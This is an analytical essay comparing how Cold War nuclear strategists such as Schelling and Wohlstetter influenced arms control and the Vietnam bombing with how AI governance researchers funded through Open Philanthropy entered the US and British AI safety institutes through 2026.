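The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) that American experts created the shared practice of nuclear arms control. He called them an epistemic community, a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims and whom governments consult when they are uncertain. The uncertainty was unusually deep because nobody had fought a war between two nuclear powers. Enthoven reportedly told a general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. Leaders therefore based their expectations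 partly on abstract models.

Adler's account has three steps, and the first is innovation. The best evidence that the ideas had to come from outsiders is how strange they seemed to the armed services. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote that most senior officers thought the ideas odd because they seemed to imply that the United States perhaps should not target Soviet forces or even defend its own cities. An air force was unlikely to reach that conclusion on its own. The ideas also had an audience outside the government, where the book version of the Daedalus issue sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard of for such a specialized work.

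The second step is selection, in which politicians choose some of the experts' ideas and ignore others. Adler's main example, from after 1963, is defense against ballistic missiles. By Schelling's reasoning, defending American cities would weaken the Soviet ability to retaliate, so Moscow would build more missiles to get through. Wiesner and Herbert York, a physicist who had run research at the Pentagon, made a similar argument in a 1964 article. McNamara worried about the same "action-reaction phenomenon." In 1969 scientists testified to Congress against the Nixon administration's Safeguard system, and in 1972 the two powers signed a treaty that strictly limited such defenses.

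In the third step, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings between scientists. The American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defense and the arms race at a conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. A group of American and Soviet disarmament specialists began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. In 1963, Dinerstein and two RAND colleagues had noted that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in technical arms control, but a later observer saw signs that they took it more seriously after the Cuban missile crisis.

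This last step has the weakest evidence. When McNamara argued against missile defenses at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defending one's people was perfectly moral. Adler himself lists other reasons for Moscow to sign the treaty in 1972, none of which required accepting Schelling's theory. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in technology, they wanted to make their new equality with the United States permanent, and they hoped to move money to the civilian economy.

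The American experts also disagreed about missile defense. Wohlstetter testified for Safeguard, and Kahn and Brennan wrote in favor of missile defense, while Wiesner and Abram Chayes edited a book against it. Nitze called Wiesner and York's article "outrageous." Adler allows for this by describing the community as several factions with some common ground. But if people on both sides of a dispute belong to the community, its influence cannot explain which side won.

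### Kuklick's objection

The historian Bruce Kuklick thinks the experts mattered much less. His book *Blind Oracles* (2006) follows defense intellectuals from the 1940s to the 1970s. According to the publisher's summary, many of the most brilliant supplied "at best, a rationale for policies adopted for political reasons," while those with real influence, such as Henry Kissinger, understood how power worked.

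He opens with Rostow's attempt to write a national security policy for Kennedy. McNamara's civilian strategists thought the draft should be thrown away, and Kaysen called it "bean soup." Bundy objected to the idea that anyone could write down a doctrine for the United States apart from the decisions of the president and the people around him. This shows that an intellectual could hold high office and still have his ideas rejected. But Kaysen and Bundy were Harvard academics themselves, and Bundy had recommended Schelling's Berlin paper to Kennedy. They were rejecting Rostow's ideas, and perhaps grand doctrine itself, more than expert advice in general.

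Kuklick's argument is stronger for the 1950s. According to Origins' review of *Blind Oracles*, he holds that RAND's work had little influence on Eisenhower, and that the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they justified a bigger budget. That slightly understates the influence of the study of bomber bases, which the Air Force partly followed.

Several of the policies also had origins outside RAND and the Cambridge seminars. The Navy started its Polaris submarine missile program in the mid-1950s, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. RAND's warnings about vulnerable bombers were secret and went to the Air Force, the Navy's rival, so they are an unlikely cause of Polaris. Wohlstetter's argument better explains why McNamara sped up the program than why it existed.

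Eisenhower's scientists had also begun work on the test ban. After Sputnik, Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee, and members such as Hans Bethe and the physicist I. I. Rabi used it to push him toward a ban (Bridger 2011, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*). Many of these men had worked on the atomic bomb and felt responsible for it. Weisskopf, who later showed Szilard's article to the editor of *Daedalus*, thought the bombing of Nagasaki was a crime. These scientists wanted to limit nuclear weapons long before anyone had a theory of stable deterrence.

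Adler would count Eisenhower's scientists as part of the expert community he describes, so their early work supports his argument but weakens the claims of Schelling, Wohlstetter and their colleagues. Much of the disagreement between Adler and Kuklick comes from how broadly they define that community. Expert influence on the test ban is much easier to find if the definition includes Wiesner, Bethe and Kistiakowsky than if it covers only the civilian strategists.

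Wiesner is also an exception to the view that analysis supplied methods but no motives, because technical work seems to have changed what he wanted the government to do. He recalled that working on the Gaither study convinced him that no military effort could protect Americans in a major nuclear war if the Soviet Union tried to match it. He took up disarmament after that.

### Why vocabulary is weak evidence

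Officials used the strategists' language constantly. Schwarz, the former RAND analyst, thinks the concepts and vocabulary of Schelling, Wohlstetter, Kahn and their colleague Bernard Brodie defined how American elites thought about deterrence throughout the Cold War. Adler and Kuklick would both expect this, because an official would sound like Schelling whether Schelling had persuaded him or he just wanted a respectable argument for something he had already decided.

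An official's use of a strategist's terms is only weak evidence that the strategist persuaded him. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 80 percent of persuaded officials use the terms, and so do 60 percent of officials who had already made up their minds. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, finding the terms in an official's memo raises the chance that he was persuaded only from 50 to 57 percent.

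Better evidence would be an official who changed course after hearing an argument, particularly against his own organization's advice. McNamara's response to Kaufmann's briefing comes closest. He was new to the Pentagon and changed the war plan he had inherited, so it is hard to argue that the briefing only gave him a rationale for a policy he already held. His later doctrine of assured destruction fits Kuklick's account better, since it changed his case for the budget more than it changed the targeting.

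### Older roots

Schelling wrote in his Daedalus essay that the revolution in thinking about arms control had barely started. But *The Development of American Arms Control Thought, 1945–1960*, Jennifer Sims's 1985 dissertation at Johns Hopkins, traced the ideas of the late 1950s back to arguments that followed the first atomic bombs. Adler relied heavily on Sims, a political scientist.

Some early proposals were far more ambitious than anything Schelling suggested. During the war the Danish physicist Niels Bohr lobbied for early talks with the Soviet Union about international control of nuclear weapons, but Churchill quickly blocked the idea. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch plan, which would have given an international body a near monopoly on atomic energy and the right to intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and was not interested. According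 to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), nearly a decade passed before the next serious effort.

Meanwhile, writers in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* explored more limited ideas. In 1949, Szilard appealed for "a truce not a peace." In May 1956, the magazine published "Securing Peace Through Military Technology" and "Design for Deterrence," whose titles suggest an interest in building safer forces as well as abolishing them. Wohlstetter's "Delicate Balance" came out two and a half years later.

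Even the idea of sparing cities was old. William Borden's book *There Will Be No Time* (1946) predicted that nuclear powers would attack each other's military bases and leave the cities alone, because both sides' cities were vulnerable. Kaufmann briefed McNamara on such a strategy fifteen years later. By then the United States had missiles that could survive an attack, and a secretary of defense who wanted alternatives to the existing war plan.

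This history weakens the case for the strategists' originality more than the case for their influence. Someone still had to turn scattered suggestions into a consistent argument, and Schelling and his colleagues did that. But Sims's account suggests that officials could have found many of the same ideas elsewhere if they had looked.

### The hot line and the test ban

One way to test the strategists' influence is to imagine events without them, and then without each rival cause. The table gives rough judgments for each case.

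| If this had been missing | The hot line | The limited test ban |
|---|---|---|
| The civilian strategists | Probably still agreed, but later | Much the same treaty |
| The Cuban missile crisis | Might have stayed in the disarmament plans for years | Probably no treaty in 1963 |
| British pressure | Little difference | Possibly no new approach to Khrushchev in 1963 |
| Kennedy's own interest | Slower, since some officials disliked it | Probably no treaty in 1963 |

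The CIA memo of April 1961 is the strongest document on the hot line, because it shows that eighteen months before the missile crisis, officials were examining how a link would work. The documents contain much less evidence of who persuaded them. Adler based his account on interviews and a later book by William Ury, and the other accounts conflict. Without Schelling, officials would still have had Jess Gorkin's public campaign, and would still have learned from the crisis that urgent messages could take hours.

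The idea predated the crisis, though, since both governments' disarmament plans already included better communications. The United States proposed the link as a separate measure 45 days after Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. It moved that quickly partly because officials had already done much of the work, and the strategists probably deserve some credit for this.

The strategists contributed less to the test ban. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, called for a halt to testing in April 1954, after fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Adlai Stevenson made stopping hydrogen bomb tests an issue in the 1956 presidential election. In April 1959, more than a year before the Daedalus issue, Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a ban on tests in the atmosphere alone. Khrushchev turned it down, but four years later he accepted a similar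 treaty.

The main change by 1963 was in the Soviet answer, most likely because of the missile crisis. British pressure also helped, and it began before Kennedy's election. Macmillan suggested a yearly quota of inspections to Khrushchev in Moscow in 1959, and in 1960 he pressed Eisenhower to accept a moratorium on small underground tests. He pressed Kennedy just as persistently in 1963.

Kennedy's interest in arms control was partly his own and partly political. In March 1960 he proposed a government institute for arms control research, and in a televised debate that October he warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by 1964. Cambridge professors, including Wiesner, were already advising him, so his interest is hard to separate from theirs. But his main argument for the treaty was his fear of more nuclear powers, which did not depend on Schelling's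 theory of surprise attack.

Experts still affected how and when the two governments reached the treaty. ACDA's lawyers had a text ready, and Bridger gives Wiesner a key role in the treaty's ratification. If Goodby is right that the decision would otherwise have waited for a second term, Lyndon Johnson would have had to take up the negotiations, because Kennedy was killed in November 1963.

### Graduated pressure and the bombing of North Vietnam

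The strategists' ideas may have had their most damaging effect in Vietnam. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished taking something by force from persuading an enemy to give it up by threatening further damage. To persuade an enemy, a government might begin with limited attacks, show that it could do worse, and pause to let the enemy comply. His Berlin paper had used similar reasoning about nuclear weapons.

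McNaughton brought this way of thinking into planning for Vietnam. In 1964 he became assistant secretary of defense for ISA, Nitze's old post. That May, Bundy told Johnson that McNaughton was preparing a plan for graduated military action against North Vietnam. The aim was to hurt the country without destroying it, so that its leaders would stop supporting the war in the South. By November one of the administration's main options was a "progressive squeeze-and-talk," in which bombing would increase slowly while Washington remained willing to negotiate. The Joint Chiefs wanted heavier attacks sooner. The sustained bombing campaign, called Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965.

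Some simple algebra shows what the plan needed in order to work. Let *C* be the cost to North Vietnam of giving up the war in the South. Let *D* be the damage it expects if it refuses, and *d* the damage it still expects if it gives in. It has a reason to give in only if

$$D - d > C$$

Suppose *C* is 100, *D* is 60 and *d* is 10. Giving in prevents a loss of 50 but causes a loss of 100, so North Vietnam keeps fighting. Raising *D* slowly may not help, because the government has time to move its factories, disperse its fuel and repair its roads. A vague demand raises *d*, because North Vietnam cannot be sure what would stop the bombing. *C* was very large because North Vietnam's leaders had been fighting for a united country for twenty years.

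Schelling seems to have seen part of this problem beforehand. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Fred Kaplan writes that McNaughton asked Schelling what kind of bombing campaign would work. They tried to think of something the United States could ask North Vietnam to stop doing. North Vietnam had to be willing to comply, Americans had to be able to see that it had, and it could not be able to simply start again after the bombing ended. They found nothing that fit. Schelling did conclude that the bombing would succeed within about three weeks or not at all, but Rolling Thunder lasted three years and eight months.

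If Kaplan's account is accurate, Schelling gave McNaughton a sensible test, and the campaign failed it. But Schelling had also made graduated violence sound like something a skilled government could manage. In *Arms and Influence* he praised the air strikes that followed the Gulf of Tonkin incidents of August 1964 as a fitting reply. He also argued that a country might need to fight for places of little value in themselves to show that it kept its commitments. In a memo of March 1965, McNaughton wrote that 70 percent of the American purpose in Vietnam was to avoid a humiliating defeat. Schelling's theory could justify that aim, although American officials had worried about their credibility since the 1940s.

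Schelling therefore shares some responsibility for the method of the bombing and much less for the decision to fight. Johnson and his senior advisers made that decision, and they had other reasons for raising the pressure slowly. China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, and Johnson did not want to provoke another Chinese intervention. Schelling later turned against the war openly. In May 1970 he and other Harvard professors went to Washington to tell Kissinger that they opposed the invasion of Cambodia.

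Kuklick also traces the bombing to a misreading of the Cuban missile crisis. According to Origins, he argues that Kennedy's advisers credited their own careful escalation when the Soviet Union had been bluffing, and then tried the same method in Vietnam. "Bluffing" is a doubtful word for a government that had put real missiles and warheads in Cuba. But pressure alone did not end the crisis. Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and most of the people who drew lessons from the crisis in 1965 did not know about that promise.

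Kuklick's position has some tension in it. If experts mostly justified what politicians already wanted, they can hardly deserve much of the blame for Vietnam. He could reasonably answer that the experts had less effect on whether the country fought than on how it fought and how confident its leaders felt. The same answer would apply to arms control, where the strategists influenced the details of several policies but did not originate their main purpose.

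RAND's record on the Vietnam War is mixed. Schwarz writes that RAND analysts in high Pentagon posts planned bombing strategies and assessed the progress of pacification. Yet much of RAND's field research suggested that the United States could not win. In 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, cited RAND's work on enemy morale when he warned Johnson against sending ground troops, but the research did not change Johnson's decision.

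Kistiakowsky had a similar experience later in the war. He helped design an electronic barrier to detect soldiers and supplies moving south, hoping it would replace some of the fighting and shorten the war. According to Bridger, military leaders used his work to promote the outcomes he had wanted to prevent, and he quietly resigned as an adviser.

### What Schelling thought had gone wrong by 1985

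In 1969 Schelling was still optimistic about arms control. He told a House subcommittee that the prospect of serious talks could not be more different from the "fantasy and pretense" about complete disarmament at the start of the decade. He thought the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main test for both choosing weapons and designing agreements.

Schelling had changed his mind by the winter of 1985, when *Foreign Affairs* published his article "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" Relations with Moscow were terrible, and according to Arms Control Wonk (2013), hawks in the Reagan administration were using a long list of alleged Soviet violations, some of them real, to block new agreements. Schelling thought the trouble had started before Reagan. He saw real progress from the late 1950s to the missile defense treaty of 1972, but argued that negotiators had since concentrated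 on how many weapons each side had and neglected what kind they were.

The MX missile shows why Schelling worried about treaties that count only missiles. It carried ten warheads, and the United States planned to put it in fixed silos. If one attacking warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo, two have a 75 percent chance. An attacker could therefore use two warheads to destroy an average of 7.5. A treaty that counts only missiles gives both sides a reason to put more warheads on each one, which makes striking first more attractive. Schelling thought the negotiations were helping to build support for the MX, because its supporters said the country needed it to bargain with. He still saw more promise in the kind of reciprocal restraint he had written about in 1960.

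By 1985 both governments had used the language of arms control for two decades, often for purposes Schelling disliked. The historian James Cameron, who begins an essay with Schelling's unhappiness that year, explains the arms control system by the superpowers' shared interests and the American commitment to defend allies. On this view, agreements depended on what the two governments wanted, and good theory could not make up for a lack of common interest. The two governments could also agree when experts did not expect it. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev surprised nearly everyone in the field by agreeing to eliminate their intermediate- and shorter-range missiles.

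## How have AI governance researchers moved into government?

AI governance researchers study how governments and companies should control advanced AI systems. Very few of them held government posts before 2021. Many who have joined government since then came through a small group of universities, think tanks and nonprofits, and one donor supported most of these organizations.

### The institutions and who paid for them

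The donor was Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025), which mainly gives away the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In the mid-2010s its staff decided that advanced AI might cause a global catastrophe and that too few people were working to prevent one. They had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and some members took up AI policy for that reason.

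| Institution | What it offered future officials | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (2005–2024), and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began there | Research training and fellowships | Donations, including Open Philanthropy's |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Research on AI, China and computer chips for a national security audience | $55 million from Open Philanthropy at its launch in 2019 |
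| RAND | Policy research, fellowships and long-standing government contacts | Mostly government contracts, plus more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Paid placements in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Open Philanthropy was the main early funder |
| METR | Practice in testing AI models for dangerous abilities | Donations |

Horizon's fellowship program recruits people who know about AI or biotechnology, trains them in how Washington works, and pays them while they spend a year or two in a congressional office. These offices have small budgets, and one aide may cover technology along with several other subjects. The office gets an expert for free, and the fellow gets contacts and experience that help them find a permanent job.

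METR tests models much as a government testing body would, so people who had done similar work were obvious recruits for such a body. Other nonprofits have since approached the security agencies directly. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set up a Frontier Security Institute to work with those agencies. It also appointed Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, as president of CAIS.

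### Matheny and Buchanan

Jason Matheny has moved between research and government several times. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then joined IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. He directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018 and founded CSET in January 2019. In March 2021 he joined the Biden White House, where he worked on technology and national security for the National Security Council and the science office. He left to become president of RAND in July 2022. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, but Matheny had already directed IARPA by then, so that funding did not start his government career.

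Ben Buchanan took a more typical path from academia to Washington. He taught at Georgetown, wrote books on cyberattacks and AI, and led CSET's work on the overlap between the two. He joined the White House science office in 2021, moved to the National Security Council, and became the White House's special adviser on AI in 2023. He left when Biden's term ended in January 2025 and took a teaching post at Johns Hopkins.

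Saif Khan, an analyst at CSET, argued that the United States and its allies could limit China's access to advanced chips by restricting sales of the machines that make them. He then joined the National Security Council staff, and while he was there, in October 2022, the Biden administration imposed controls of this kind. Officials in the first Trump administration had already worked to keep the most advanced of these machines out of China, so Khan was not the only cause.

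### The dispute over donors

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices and federal agencies. In December, he reported that RAND, which had received money from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft parts of the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October. The two reports started an argument about who was shaping American AI policy.

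The disputed part of the order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best-known large model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold.

Researchers who studied harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, thought the fellows would steer Congress toward speculative catastrophes. Other critics thought that licensing rules for powerful models, which some people in the network favored, would protect the leading companies from competition. They pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy's former co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

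Members of both parties on the House science committee had a narrower worry. In December 2023 they wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that was setting up an AI safety institute. They had heard that NIST planned to fund outside groups, reportedly including RAND, without publicly explaining how it would choose them. They also thought that much AI safety research was poor because researchers mostly cited one another.

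Horizon replied that its funders had no part in choosing or placing fellows, that the host offices supervised the fellows, and that it did not tell them what positions to take. RAND said that officials had asked for its help, as they had for decades, and that it applied its usual standards of independence. Outside groups had long paid for congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such fellowships since 1973, and in 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies paid for a group of its fellows who worked on AI.

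These replies answer the charge that donors gave orders better than the charge that donors influenced who helped make policy. A donor that funds people who already think AI could be catastrophic does not have to tell them what to write. But the reporting rule is weak evidence that the network took over the order, which ran to more than a hundred pages and also covered discrimination, privacy and workers. The rule did not affect small companies, which makes it a poor example of protecting large ones. The influence did not last, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

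### Paul Christiano and the first US institute

After the October 2023 order, the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models and study their risks. It put the institute inside NIST, which had more than 120 years of experience with measurement but no power to regulate AI companies.

Paul Christiano was the US AI Safety Institute's best-known appointment from AI safety research. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he worked on making models do what people want, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. According to his official NIST biography, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, he also launched a project that evaluated companies' models and later became METR. As the institute's head of AI safety, he was to design and run tests for model abilities that concerned national security.

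The appointment was controversial. VentureBeat had reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff objected to Christiano's links to effective altruism, and that some might resign. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an AI "doomer" who had once predicted a 50 percent chance that AI would end in doom. His own written estimates from 2023 were a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 20 percent chance that most people would die in that period.

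NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists seven leaders of the institute as of April 2024, and Christiano was the only one known mainly for research on AI alignment. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had come from the White House, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, from NIST. According to FedScoop, the five new appointees included serving officials and academics from Stanford and the University of Southern California.

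The institute had no legal right to see anyone's models, so it needed agreements. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to give the companies feedback together with its British counterpart. Late that year the two institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

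### The renaming of 2025

Kelly left in February 2025. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

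Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that the core mission remained the same under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the focus had shifted from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition.

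The center's list of tasks partly supports both of them. Its staff would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. But Lutnick told them to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," a phrase that applies more clearly to testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon than to research on whether future systems will escape human control. He also gave them the new tasks of looking for back doors and hidden foreign influence in other countries' AI systems and opposing foreign regulations that burdened American companies.

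Some AI policy writers could still enter government after the change of president. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who had criticized heavy regulation of AI, joined the White House science office in April 2025 and helped write the administration's AI Action Plan before leaving that August. He came from outside the network that Open Philanthropy had funded, which suggests that the administration objected more to particular views and affiliations than to expertise.

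### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, to direct CAISI. He had studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, first at Berkeley and OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, which relied on the Washington Post, the White House had him removed within days, after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic.

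Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, publicly accused the company of using fear to win regulations that suited it. So officials may have worried about Burns's loyalty, or about a director testing his former employer's products. The second worry would be reasonable, but the usual remedy is to keep an official out of decisions about that employer. Removing Burns also kept him from working on every other company's models.

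His replacement, Chris Fall, had a more conventional government career and no comparable record in AI safety research. He had held senior research posts at the Navy and the Energy Department, then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

CAISI's access to models grew while he was there. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with its earlier partners. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not released. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still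 be able to answer it, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and some of the work could be classified.

Fall resigned in July, after about three months. A Commerce Department official told reporters that everyone had always understood his appointment to be temporary. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall was leaving at a delicate time, when the administration was relying on companies to submit their models for voluntary review. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had still not done so in November.

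Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wanted Congress to write CAISI into law as a permanent part of NIST. A law could give CAISI a more stable mandate and budget, but would not by itself stop a president from replacing the director.

### Closer to the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order changed no statute and that for now the two terms mean the same thing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost exactly the tasks that Lutnick set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI."

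The more important changes were in who directed AI policy. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Neither Clayton nor any of these five members came from AI governance research.

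A week later the technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes the report. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. If so, the White House was involved well before Clayton's appointment.

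In November two former officials described the arrangement differently, saying that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* did not name the former officials because they feared reprisals against people still working at the center. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. In both accounts, control was moving away from the Commerce Department, but it is unclear whether any staff had moved.

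The center had also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It had published regularly earlier in the year. NIST posted an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro after tests in April, along with a review of how organizations monitor AI systems after release. In late November the center's home page still featured an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which had come out in June.

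Some people outside the government told the Associated Press that moving the center closer to Trump could bring more attention and money. Others worried that officials would soften findings that embarrassed AI companies. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thought treating model safety as a national security matter would bring more secrecy and push aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

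The halt in publication makes the critics' worry harder to dismiss. If the center normally published its results, an official who suppressed a finding might be exposed, because the company or an outside tester could notice that it was missing. If the center publishes nothing, nobody outside the government can tell a suppressed finding from a test that was never run. But secrecy may also have innocent reasons, since a detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers, and companies may share unreleased models only if the results stay private.

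The center is also small for its job. It receives $10 million a year. Testing has become more laborious as companies release agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so someone has to examine every step.

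Meanwhile, the administration was asking companies to do more of the checking themselves. Six of them had signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September. On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn had asked in November what role government testing would play if the largest companies hired their own evaluators, and the December schedule did not settle that question.

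The Justice Department created its own task force in November to protect American AI from foreign agents, criminals and fraud. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the attorney general as saying the task force would work with Clayton. By December, several offices had a role in AI security, and the one set up to test models had no permanent director.

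### Irving, Leung and the British institute

Britain started a few months earlier and spent much more. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, began recruiting researchers for it from universities and AI companies. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, during the international summit at Bletchley Park. It advertised technical salaries of up to about £145,000, far above normal civil service pay but well below what a leading AI company might offer.

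Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind, joined the British institute as a research director in early 2024 and later became its chief scientist. At OpenAI in 2018, he, Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had proposed that people could supervise advanced AI by having two systems debate each other in front of a human judge. For a time, Irving and Christiano held senior research posts in the British and American institutes while Amodei ran Anthropic, whose models both institutes tested.

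Jade Leung came from governance research. She wrote her Oxford doctorate on the politics of emerging technologies, helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, and worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the British institute, where she became chief technology officer. In 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, also made her his adviser on AI, which gave her access to him while the institute's staff remained outside his office.

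The British government renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the AI Security Institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks and not deal with bias or freedom of speech. His description sounded much like the American change, but Irving and Leung stayed, and the institute continued to study whether AI systems might escape human control.

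| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About £66 million |
| Names since 2023 | AI Safety Institute, CAISI, CAISSI | AI Safety Institute, AI Security Institute |
| Model access | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Publication | Safety reports stopped by August 2026 | Research papers, testing software and a general report in 2025 |

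According to the Associated Press, the American budget was about an eighth of the British one, even though most of the leading AI companies are American. That ratio implies roughly $80 million for Britain, which fits the figure in the table. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025.

More money did not immediately get the British institute access to unreleased models. In April 2024 Politico reported that several large companies had not let it test their models before release, despite their promises at Bletchley Park. That June Anthropic let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in advance, and the institute's staff shared the results with the Americans. The institute still needed companies' consent to test their models and could not block a release.

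Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that models could complete rose from about a tenth in early 2024 to about half by late 2025. The testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, but this was getting harder. Experts needed about ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

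Results like these help a government decide how worried to be, but they are less useful to someone choosing between companies, because the institute mostly combined its results without naming the models. Its staff had to publish enough to inform the public without losing the cooperation of the companies whose models they tested.

### From government to the companies

Several officials have moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked at CSET before handling technology policy for Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic. The companies gained people who had contacts in Washington and knew how decisions were made there.

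This creates a conflict of interest, because an official who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. But a government that refused to hire anyone with company experience would lose many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models, since much of that work happens inside the companies. Burns's removal may have discouraged others from applying, whatever they thought of Anthropic.

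Christiano's case is unusual because his government job may have overlapped with his role at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation has appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees the company's safety and security practices. He will also be a nonvoting observer on the company's own board. The announcement describes his work at CAISI in the present tense, so he apparently still worked for the government when the foundation chose him.

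## How far does the comparison between 1961 and AI hold?

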